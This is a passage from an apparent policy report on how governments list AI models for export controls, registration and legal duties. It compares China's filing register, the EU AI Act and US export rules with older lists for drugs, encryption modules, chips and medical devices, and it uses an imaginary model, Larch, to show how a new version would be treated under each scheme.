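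Since the entry named no model, a new version above the threshold needed a licence from the day it existed. BIS also left out closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. Restricting weights achieves little when a foreign buyer can download better ones for free. The entry could therefore come to cover fewer models without being amended, because each stronger open-weight release could free some closed models from the licence requirement. Developers had to follow what their rivals published to know whether their own weights needed a licence.

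The rule took effect at once, but exporters had 120 days from publication to comply with most of it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*. That period ended on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. In June 2026, Mayer Brown still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. The first US list entry written for AI models was therefore never applied in practice, so there is no evidence of whether developers would have redesigned their models to avoid it.

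### China's proposal of October 2026

China has its own export list, the *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The others concern biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. The ministries would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict 26, according to a commerce ministry spokesperson (新华网, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

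The draft lists kinds of technology, not individual models. It would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and require a licence for AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports two more proposed bans, on models trained on the state's most sensitive data and on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A model of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would need a licence.

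According to the magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, other large models need a licence if they meet any one of three tests: at least 10^26 operations of computing, at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is below the size limit, but it would still need a licence because of its ranking if its weights were not already public.

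The ranking test therefore guards well against redesign, since a developer cannot escape it by building a smaller model that works just as well. It is also the hardest of the three to apply, because an exporter would need to know whose ranking counts and on what date. An unchanged model could drop from ninth place to eleventh after the exporter signs a contract but before it delivers the weights.

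The tests for agents look more exact, but the results depend on the jobs used in the test. Planning technology needs a licence if it can break a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and a success rate of at least 90% on each step. This threshold is lower than it sounds. If every step had to succeed and failures were independent, an agent that only just met it would finish a 20-step job about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20). A developer who tested its agent on hard jobs could report 85% per step and need no licence, while another who tested the same agent on easier jobs would need one.

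Under the draft, the ministries would exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, as well as access to a restricted model through websites, apps and APIs. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that this could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while the government watches transfers of the underlying technology. Installing a restricted model on computers overseas would count as an export, though a developer that used its own cloud there could get an automatic licence.

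Publishing a model's weights for the first time would also qualify for an automatic licence. Once the weights are public, the exemption applies and foreigners can copy them freely, so the draft does little to contain a model whose developer is willing to publish its weights. 荣 points out that ERNIE 5.0 cannot use the exemption because its weights are closed. The draft would treat a private sale to one foreign customer more strictly than a release to everyone.

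American practice on remote access was long consistent with China's draft. According to Mayer Brown, BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Congress has been considering a bill to extend the law to such access. The letter to Anthropic, however, treated access to a model as an export. Whether access counts as an export matters for AI because a foreign user can get a model's help with a cyberattack without having the weights.

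The registration requirement took effect on the day it was announced, before the public had commented. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, China's Ministry of Commerce requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control, including in deals already under way. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and received the rights they needed to release models as open source and license them abroad, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The report comes from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, and neither company had confirmed it at the time.

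The ministries promise to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. Lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天, in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, that officials had already kept adjusting the AI criteria over several months to keep up with the industry. By late October, companies were more concerned with whether clearer instructions on applying the rules would follow. Fixed numbers such as two trillion parameters will need more updating than the ranking test, which adjusts automatically.

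### Three ways to list a drug

Drug law has dealt with redesign for longer. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. A typical entry names one molecule, which a chemist can identify in a laboratory and a seller can look up. But another chemist can move or replace a few atoms to make an unscheduled molecule with much the same effect.

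The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add a molecule to the controlled drug schedules by ordinary rulemaking, which includes a scientific and medical evaluation by the health department. If the DEA finds an imminent hazard to public safety, it can schedule the molecule temporarily after 30 days' notice. The temporary listing lasts two years and can be extended for a third while officials work on a permanent one. As with 0Y521, officials can act before they complete the case, but they still have to know which molecule to name.

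Congress passed a rule on analogues in 1986 to cover molecules not yet listed in the drug schedules. Prosecutors can treat a substance meant for human consumption as a Schedule I drug if its chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. Most courts also require that the substance have a substantially similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or that the seller presented it as having such an effect or intended it to. The rule applies from the day someone first makes the molecule, so a small change to a drug's structure no longer guarantees that the new version is outside the law.

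The rule makes the law less certain because "substantially similar" has no fixed chemical meaning. Expert witnesses disagree about it, and one jury's verdict does not settle a molecule's status for the next trial. In 1992 prosecutors in Colorado compared alphaethyltryptamine, a stimulant, with two listed hallucinogens. After chemists disagreed over whether the structures were similar, a federal court held that the law was too vague to apply to the drug. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court added a safeguard by requiring prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled or the features that made it an analogue.

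Officials tried a third method for chemical variants of fentanyl, a very strong opioid painkiller. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily placed all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, and Congress made this permanent in July 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act. The definition lists five places where a chemist might alter the fentanyl molecule and the kinds of change that count at each. One such change is replacing a group of atoms called the propionyl group with another group of the same chemical type. A molecule that differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes belongs to the class, even if nobody has made it.

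A chemist can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to the class, without arguing about similarity, so the class rule covers thousands of possible molecules and keeps most of the certainty of a named entry. However, the rule does not consider what a molecule does. Some members may have no opioid effect, and one that blocked opioids could be useful against overdoses, yet researchers must study such molecules under Schedule I rules, which the 2025 act only partly relaxed. The definition also does not cover nitazenes, another family of strong opioids, because their structure is different.

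An authority could write a duty list for AI models in any of these ways. It could name Larch version 1, which would make the developer's duties clear until it released version 2. It could cover any model substantially similar to Larch, which would include a rival's imitation but leave developers and courts to argue over which abilities to compare. Or it could cover every model that descends from Larch's pre-training run, the counterpart of the fentanyl class. The developer's records would settle most cases, but the entry would cover harmless descendants as well as dangerous ones. It would also miss a model that another company had trained from scratch on Larch's answers, even though such a model can have similar abilities without sharing Larch's weights.

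### Software updates for listed equipment

Under a 2019 law, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of communications equipment and services that national security bodies have found to pose an unacceptable risk. The first list, in 2021, named equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. Since 2022 the FCC has refused to authorise new models of listed equipment. Sellers need that authorisation before they can market most devices that use radio, so listing amounts to a ban on new models.

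More recent entries cover whole categories of product based on where they are made. The FCC added foreign-made drones in December 2025 and home routers in 2026, and later measures extended to power inverters and advanced robots, according to CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). A maker can take its product out of the category only by moving production or winning an exemption, not by redesigning it. The drawback is that a safe foreign router falls under the same entry as a compromised one.

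People could keep using the drones and routers they already owned. But FCC rules restrict changes to the authorised design of listed equipment, and a software update can count as such a change. Without an exception, the listing could have stopped makers from fixing security holes in devices that officials had listed for security reasons. The FCC's engineering office therefore issued waivers so that already authorised drones and routers could keep receiving updates that protect users. The first waivers were due to expire in early 2027.

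For a listed AI model, a waiver for "security updates" would cover a new classifier that blocks dangerous requests. It is less clear whether the waiver would cover version 2 of Larch, which combines a fix with improved coding ability.

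## Statistical studies of delay and redesign under older lists

Older product lists have existed long enough for researchers to measure how long products wait to be listed and what makers and sellers do afterward.

### Waiting for a payment list

The European drug industry publishes the fullest recent figures on waiting times. *EFPIA Patients W.A.I.T. Indicator 2025 Survey* (Newton, Stoddart and colleagues, 2026) checked which of 168 new medicines approved by the European Union between 2021 and 2024 were on the public reimbursement lists of 36 countries by January 2026. In the Union, the wait from approval to listing averaged 597 days, with a median of 532. The average in the 2019 survey was 504 days. The average wait was 158 days in Germany and 1,110 in Romania. German insurers pay for most new medicines from launch and negotiate the price afterwards, so patients there don't have to wait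 for the negotiations to end.

National industry associations supplied the data, and their members would profit from faster listing. The averages also leave out every medicine that a country had not yet listed, on average more than half of them. A medicine still waiting after four years is not counted, so 597 days may well be too low. The delay is measured from approval, even if the company takes a year to apply for reimbursement or never applies in a small country, so officials are responsible for only part of it.

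A model updated every six weeks would go through 14 versions in 597 days. Much of the wait for medicines comes from arguments over price, which a permission list for AI models would not need. But the medicines had all passed the same European review, so the gap between Germany and Romania probably has more to do with procedures, budgets and companies' choices than with the science. Those factors could also make an AI list fast or slow.

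### What deadlines do to reviewers

A deadline is an obvious remedy for slow listing. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted target times for its reviews. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the change to 9.9 months in the decade to 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so the deadlines were not solely responsible for the drop.

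Researchers have argued since 2008 about whether the deadlines also let more dangerous drugs through. Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with all the others. He had to correct errors in his data but stood by his conclusion. His revised figures, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Spotlight*, showed severe safety problems in 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs from 1993 to 2005, against 5% of 226 others. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) and found that decisions pile up before deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 dataset had clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounders. After they fixed both problems, the link between time pressure and later safety problems was neither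 robust nor statistically significant.

Two studies from 2017 also disagree, although they cover overlapping years and almost the same number of drugs. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.05. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and found no link between the timing of the review and later boxed warnings or safety withdrawals.

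The two studies counted different things. Downing and colleagues included biologics, such as antibodies, and counted the FDA's safety communications, which made up 59 of their 123 events. Schick, Miller and colleagues studied only small-molecule drugs and counted only the most serious outcomes. They found 11 withdrawals and 30 drugs with new boxed warnings, the FDA's strongest label warning. With so few events, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

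Speed itself does not seem to cause the safety problems. In Downing and colleagues' data, drugs reviewed in less than 200 days had a rate of safety events less than half that of drugs with longer reviews. Perhaps easy cases finish early and hard ones take until the deadline, in which case the drugs approved near the deadline would have had more problems under any timetable.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) partly gets around this difficulty by studying deadlines that no law imposes. In the United States, 15% of drug approvals between 1980 and 2016 fell in December, nearly twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In a sample from Europe and Asia, December's share was 21%. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in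 Asia. Reviewers finishing work before a holiday would produce this pattern, and it is hard to think of a property of drugs that would.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The European estimate is statistically significant, while the American one just misses the usual 5% level. Companies did not seem to be timing their applications for a lax December review, since drugs due for a decision in December were no more dangerous than the rest. The American result held after controlling for market size, which matters because widely used drugs attract more reports. The paper's estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 lives lost each year deserves less weight, because it counts excess reported deaths as if the drugs had caused them.

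Reviewers tend to clear their desks by rushing approvals, and those in an office that reviews AI models would probably do the same. Cohen and colleagues suggest capping each month's drug approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months, or reviewing rushed approvals again before the drugs go on sale. The method used to study the problem in drugs would not work for AI models, because the first safety event in Downing and colleagues' data came a median of 4.2 years after approval, and by then a developer would have retired the model.

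### Certificates for one version of encryption software

US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use products validated under the FIPS 140 standard. The standard covers the "cryptographic module", the software or hardware that does the encrypting. An independent laboratory tests the module and sends a report to a validation programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs with the Canadian government. The certificate names the version tested. For federal customers, the validated modules are therefore a list of permitted versions, the closest older counterpart to listing every version of an AI model.

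Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that waits under FIPS 140-3, the newer edition of the standard, rose from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 the following May. The programme then issued interim certificates, which required a less rigorous review and lasted two years instead of five. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* described the queue as much improved by late 2024. Lawlor (2025), who works for another testing laboratory, told a conference a year later that the interim certificates had not shortened the waits significantly. He counted 236 modules in the government's queue, about 15 people handling them, and a total of seven validations in August and September. At that pace, the queue would take more than five years to clear.

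The programme aimed for a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by the middle of 2026. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, an Intel module that joined the queue in June 2025 took 341 days to reach the final stage, including 250 waiting for a reviewer. An Amazon module took 377 days, including 329 waiting, according to its own sec-certs entry. Two modules are too few for a reliable average, but in both cases most of the delay came before review began. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the programme assigns reports "as resources become available".

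Suppose a company finds a security hole in the certified version 3.1 of its module and fixes it in version 3.2, which has no certificate. A federal customer can keep the validated version with a known hole or install the repaired one and lose the validation. The programme has had shorter routes for revalidating a changed module, but by October 2025 it no longer accepted revalidations under the older FIPS 140-2, Lawlor reported. FIPS 140-2 certificates stayed active until 21 September 2026, when they moved to a historical list that agencies should not use for new purchases, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*. For most of a year, then, a company could sell an old module as validated but could not get a repaired version validated under FIPS 140-2.

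Encryption modules are also easier to test than chatbots. An encryption algorithm has a known correct output for a given key and input, so a laboratory can test much of a patched module automatically. No comparable set of correct answers exists for a chatbot's advice. The queue, however, came mainly from a shortage of reviewers, and an AI office with 15 reviewers would have the same problem.

### Substitutes for listed drugs

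Before 2019, China controlled fentanyl variants by listing each one by name, and chemists could invent new opioids faster than officials could ban them. Dealers exported the unlisted variants legally. On 1 May 2019 China listed the whole class, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *China to regulate all fentanyl drugs, keeping promise to Trump* (2019). The definition, reproduced by the UN drugs office (UNODC), is much like the American one and describes which changes to parts of the molecule it covers.

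Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply afterwards, but the trade continued as Mexican groups made more of the drug themselves from chemicals they bought in China. The listing's contribution to the fall is difficult to estimate. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, charted monthly customs seizures from China only until July 2020, 15 months after the measure and during the pandemic. The American class-wide listing had also been in force since February 2018, and seizures depend on how hard customs officers look.

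The same thing happened with nitazenes. TalkingDrugs' *Will China's Nitazenes Ban Work?* reports that China had listed seven of them individually before it listed the whole class. In July 2024 China added 46 psychoactive substances to its list. *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances* (Wang, 2025) cites a Chinese drug control official who said that officials had found new substitutes for those substances within a year. China listed all nitazenes in July 2025, but the same announcement named seven relatives of the anaesthetic etomidate one by one (UNODC, 2025), so if the pattern holds, an unlisted relative should appear soon.

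None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment, and the officials who report the substitutes are also asking for wider powers. Still, the same sequence has now happened twice in one country, with different drugs. Class-wide listing stopped the easiest response, a small change to the listed molecule, and pushed sellers towards the ingredients or another family of drugs.

### Chips built to fit under a limit

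The record for export chips is more precise because the limits and the products both have published numbers. Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with the 2022 rule by reducing only connection speed. Chinese buyers lost much more performance under the 2023 rule, since the H20 had less than half of the A100's processing score and was still only about 1% below the limit. Nvidia also made a Chinese version of a gaming card, the RTX 4090, reducing its score from about 5,300 to about 4,700 to stay under the limit of 4,800 for such cards.

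The H20 was weak only in what the rule measured. Its memory was faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's restricted flagship at the time, and memory speed often determines how fast a chip can generate text with a finished model. The rule was aimed at training and still allowed a chip that was good at running models, which helps explain why the 2025 letter to Nvidia also covered memory and connection speed.

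These are a few products from one company, and nobody knows what Nvidia would have sold in China without the rules. Even so, Nvidia offered a substitute within months, although a chip takes years to design and is very expensive to change. An AI developer can retrain or reconfigure a model far more cheaply. It will also release new versions for ordinary commercial reasons, so an entry that names one version would go out of date even if nobody tried to avoid it. The exact numbers would not apply to models, because a model's test score can change with the prompt, the tools and how long it runs before answering, while a chip's processing score follows from its design.

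### AI devices on the American list

The FDA already authorises AI products one at a time. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* reports that the agency's public list had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, 96% of them cleared by comparison with an older device. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* gave an earlier count of 1,247, of which the agency had authorised 253 in 2024 alone, compared with ten in the first ten years.

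A regulator can list hundreds of AI products a year. Most of the AI devices on the FDA's list do one narrow job, such as marking suspicious areas on a scan, and a company can test that job against images with known answers. That pace is therefore weak evidence of how long the FDA would need to review a general-purpose model.

The FDA also warns that the list is not comprehensive, and devices without a published decision summary have to wait for a later update. In its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA encouraged companies in 2025 to put more information in their public summaries so that it could find devices that use large language models and identify them in a future version. Someone who looked up a device on the list might therefore not learn whether it used one.

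A predetermined change control plan lets a company make agreed updates without a new application. Patryk Dabek and colleagues looked at AI devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most companies did not use one, as RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports. In 2025, 10.2% of new AI clearances included such a plan, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*, which takes the figure from the firm Innolitics.

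Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity, and it may be. But the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices only in December 2024, and a company that had already finished its tests had little reason to start again. Some companies may not plan to retrain their devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA ordinarily judges a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay largely the same, and a company can build a device that does. General-purpose AI developers, who sell frequent improvement, would have a much stronger reason to want such plans.

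### Trial entries in the German directory

Germany's directory of health apps is a payment list that can admit products on trial, before their benefit is proven. GKV-Spitzenverband, the national association of public health insurers, reports on the directory each year, most recently in *DiGA-Bericht gemäß § 33a Absatz 6 SGB V* (2026). Of 60 apps admitted on trial, 34 later gained a permanent place, about one in five of them with restrictions, and 16 left because they could not prove a benefit. These figures appear in a reply by BVMed, a medical technology trade association, which calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and complains of opaque or very high requirements for evidence.

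About a third of the 50 apps with one of these two outcomes failed, though all of them had first persuaded officials that a benefit was plausible. AI models may fail at a different rate from apps for insomnia or back pain, so the fraction would not carry over. But a plausible case plus early data was weak evidence even for a product with one stated purpose.

Early entry also costs insurers money they may not get back. Developers set their own price in the first year. A negotiated price applies retroactively from the second year, and the developer has to repay the difference. Some developers went bankrupt before repaying, which left insurers with nearly 20 million euros in open claims, according to an earlier report by GKV-Spitzenverband. The association now wants the directory to admit only apps with proof of a medical benefit. That rule would have kept out the 16 apps that failed, but it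 would also have made the 34 successful ones wait for their trials to end. Some of their developers might not have been able to pay for a trial without income from a provisional entry.

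## Official records of AI lists in China and the European Union

By 31 October 2026, China had 1,245 generative AI services on an official register, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Officials review each service before they add it. The European Union instead places duties on the most capable models without examining them first. In both places, developers seem able to update a listed product without a new entry. The European Commission has a written rule on such updates, but for China the best evidence is the register itself.

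### Who has to file in China

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. According to the law firm Han Kun's *平衡与发展* (2023), the rules don't cover research or internal use, so a bank can give a model to its own staff without filing. Article 17 applies to public services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover most chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, and must follow further procedures to change or cancel a filing, according to Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023).

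China's "filing" procedure for generative AI services involves two rounds of review, according to a guide for local companies from Guangzhou's city government. The company first assesses its own service. It then gives the provincial cyberspace office its security assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, its blocked keywords, its test questions and two kinds of test account, one with the extra content filters switched on and one without them. A lighter procedure, also called filing, covers recommendation algorithms, whose operators can file up to ten working days after launch.

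The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company can revise the documents or adjust the model and try again. If it passes, the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), repeats the review and either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

Because officials can refuse a number, the register works much like a permission list. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, warn that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, particularly if they have many users or produce illegal content. An unfiled service with few users could therefore presumably stay online for some time. App stores do part of the enforcement. In July 2023, two weeks before the rules took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT. Han Kun reported that the store told the developers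 they lacked the licences needed under earlier rules on synthetic media.

A company whose application directly calls somebody else's filed model, for example through an API (a connection between programs), only has to register the application with the local cyberspace office. It does not submit a security assessment report, and it receives a "launch number" instead of a filing number. Providers with either type of number must show it and the model's name in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

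Registration relies on an earlier review of another company's model. If that company retrains the filed model, every registered application that uses it may behave differently. The same could happen with German therapy apps.

### The test and its pass marks

Companies carry out the security assessment using a published test. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, released the first edition, TC260-003, in early 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says it sets a clear standard for the assessment under Article 17. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a step towards a national standard.

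That national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It names 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, harm to individuals such as defamation, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The sample sizes and pass marks below come from CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the final text.

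| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, by hand and by software | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
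| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last line prevents a developer from passing by making the model refuse anything that looks sensitive. The bank of questions the model must answer has to include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the model needs to give acceptable answers on these topics.

The 90% pass mark applies to all the risks together, so a model can pass despite doing badly on one of them. The bank needs only 20 questions about defamation. If it has 2,000 questions in all, a random sample of 1,000 will include about ten of those 20. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all ten would lose one percentage point. The minimum for incitement to terrorism is 50 questions, but a model that failed every one in the sample would still lose only about 2.5 points. A pass mark for each risk would prevent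 this, though it would require larger samples.

The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The 90% mark therefore applies to the model without the keyword filters that companies must also have. This explains why Guangzhou asks for test accounts with and without filters. Under the standard as written, a company cannot make a failing model pass by adding a better filter.

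The 31 risks do not explicitly include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although "endangering national security" might cover some of it. The test mostly checks what a chatbot says to the public, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computers, the ability that most worried American officials in 2026.

Companies build their own question banks, so they partly choose what they are tested on. They must update the questions at least once a month and the keyword list at least once a week. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax helped draft the standard, which probably made it more practical but also gave them a say in the pass marks. The provincial office's own tests are the main safeguard, and the standard does not specify how closely they resemble the company's tests.

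### How fast the register grows

China's register of generative AI services had 439 services at the end of June 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). By the end of the year it had 748, and local offices had registered 435 applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports 796 filed services at the end of February 2026. Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the regulator's figure of 988 for the end of June, and its *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 1,112 for the end of August.

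| 2026 | New filings | New registrations | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 48 | 46 | Digital Policy Alert |
| March and April | 72 | 49 | Digital Policy Alert |
| May and June | 120 | 68 | Yicai |
| July and August | 124 | 133 | Yicai |
| September and October | 133 | 224 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The CAC added 497 services in these ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations grew even faster, reaching 955 by the end of October. Many Chinese companies now seem to prefer to build on a model that someone else has already taken through the review.

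The CAC processes about 15 filings a week, a high rate for products this broad and roughly three times the FDA's pace for AI devices in 2024. It can work this quickly because it asks a fairly narrow question, whether the products' content is acceptable. Its pace is little evidence of how long officials would need to find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

In February 2026, Beijing officials said they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). These officials run the filing process, and their figure covers only Beijing, though the city had 216 filed models, more than anywhere else in China. The imaginary model Larch has a new version every six weeks, so if each version needed its own two-month filing, its developer would always be selling an old version.

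### Whether a new version needs a new filing

Article 17 refers to procedures for changing a filing, but neither it nor the national standard defines which model updates count as a change. The standard does require the company to reassess the model in-house after an "important" update, but it does not define "important". An assessor only has to check that the company has a procedure and a record for each such update. The standard mentions retesting after every update only as an example of what a company might do.

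In practice, most model updates evidently do not appear in the public record. The register listed 1,112 services at the start of September 2026, and developers of popular models release new versions every few weeks. If each new version had required an amendment, the CAC should have announced hundreds in September and October. It announced one change to an existing record and 133 new filings. Some of those filings may be new versions that companies filed under new names, since the notice does not separate them from new products.

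Chinese officials list a service under its product name. Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026) reported three such services for mobile phones in September, including "YOYO Claw". When a model runs on the phone itself, several versions can be in use at once. The standard requires providers to keep reminding people who have not installed a major update for a long time, so some people will be using an old version under the same filing number as everyone else. A customer who looks up the number learns that the service passed a review, but not which version officials tested.

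Version 2 of Larch could therefore probably go live in China right after an in-house assessment. The company would decide whether the update was important. China's standard calls for a management process much like the one for European carmakers' software updates, but without a separate certificate.

CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese developers compete hard and change their models quickly. If the translators are right, the review before filing matters far more than anything the standard requires afterwards, but the review's findings become less informative with each model update.

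### How a model comes under European duties

The European Union's AI Act does not require models to be reviewed before release. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should apply the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Experts disagree about the threshold's merits.

Before starting the large pre-training run, a developer must estimate how much computing it will use. The Commission considers this reasonable because companies already have to reserve the computers in advance. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the calculation. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep counting, since later training adds to the total and may take the model over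 the threshold after release.

The Commission can therefore learn of a model months before anyone can test it. This fits awkwardly with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept this exemption. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively.

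In its notice, a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The argument most likely to succeed is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, supported by benchmark scores, or by forecasts if training has not finished. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards make a capable model safe, because the purpose of the duties is to assess and reduce the risk. It also does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability, so as the most advanced models improve, an argument that fails for one model could succeed for a similar model a year later.

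If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer has to notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. Suppose Larch was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, but the Commission exempted it because its first version was mediocre. If version 5 then matched the best models on the market, the company would have to report this, and the Commission could reverse its decision. This is one of the few points in the Act where an improvement in a model's abilities is enough to trigger a new review.

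### What the published list changes

The developer of a model above the threshold has these duties whether or not the Commission has put the model on the published list. They still apply while the developer argues for an exception.

When the Commission designates a model, the date the developer's duties start depends on the reason. If the model is below the threshold but as capable or influential as the leading models, the duties start when the developer learns of the decision. If the developer should have notified the Commission and did not, the duties apply retroactively from the day the model met the condition, and the Commission can also impose a fine. If the Commission accepts a developer's argument for an exception, the duties end on the day the developer learns of that decision.

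The publication date does not matter in any of these cases, so the list records a model's legal status rather than creating it. Decisions to designate a model below the threshold or to accept an exception do change that status. A company that wants to know whether its supplier's model carries the duties would do better to ask for the Commission's decision or the compute estimate than to check the list.

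The procedure for removing models from the list is less developed than the procedure for adding them. The guidelines describe the request for reassessment after six months only for designated models. A model that crossed the compute threshold in 2025 could keep its status long after better models had overtaken it, so the list may fill up with models that are no longer considered advanced.

Official names of models with systemic risk are hard to find. Neither the European Commission's general FAQ on these rules nor its enforcement page for developers, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, identifies any. The Commission may have published a list elsewhere, but developers and customers cannot learn from these pages which models are on it.

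The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, does seem to have its own working list. On 24 August 2026 it sent developers its first formal requests for information, and it asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about their extra duties. This account comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the Union. The office must have sorted the developers before sending two sets of questions. Because a developer's duties do not depend on the list, keeping it private does not weaken them, but it does keep outsiders from checking whether the office has missed a model.

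Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model for testing, require safety measures and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A duty list can therefore lead to a ban on one model, but only after something has gone wrong. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which it had been holding with developers for a year before it got these powers. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an older model and its successor can be under different rules until then.

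### When a changed model is still the same model

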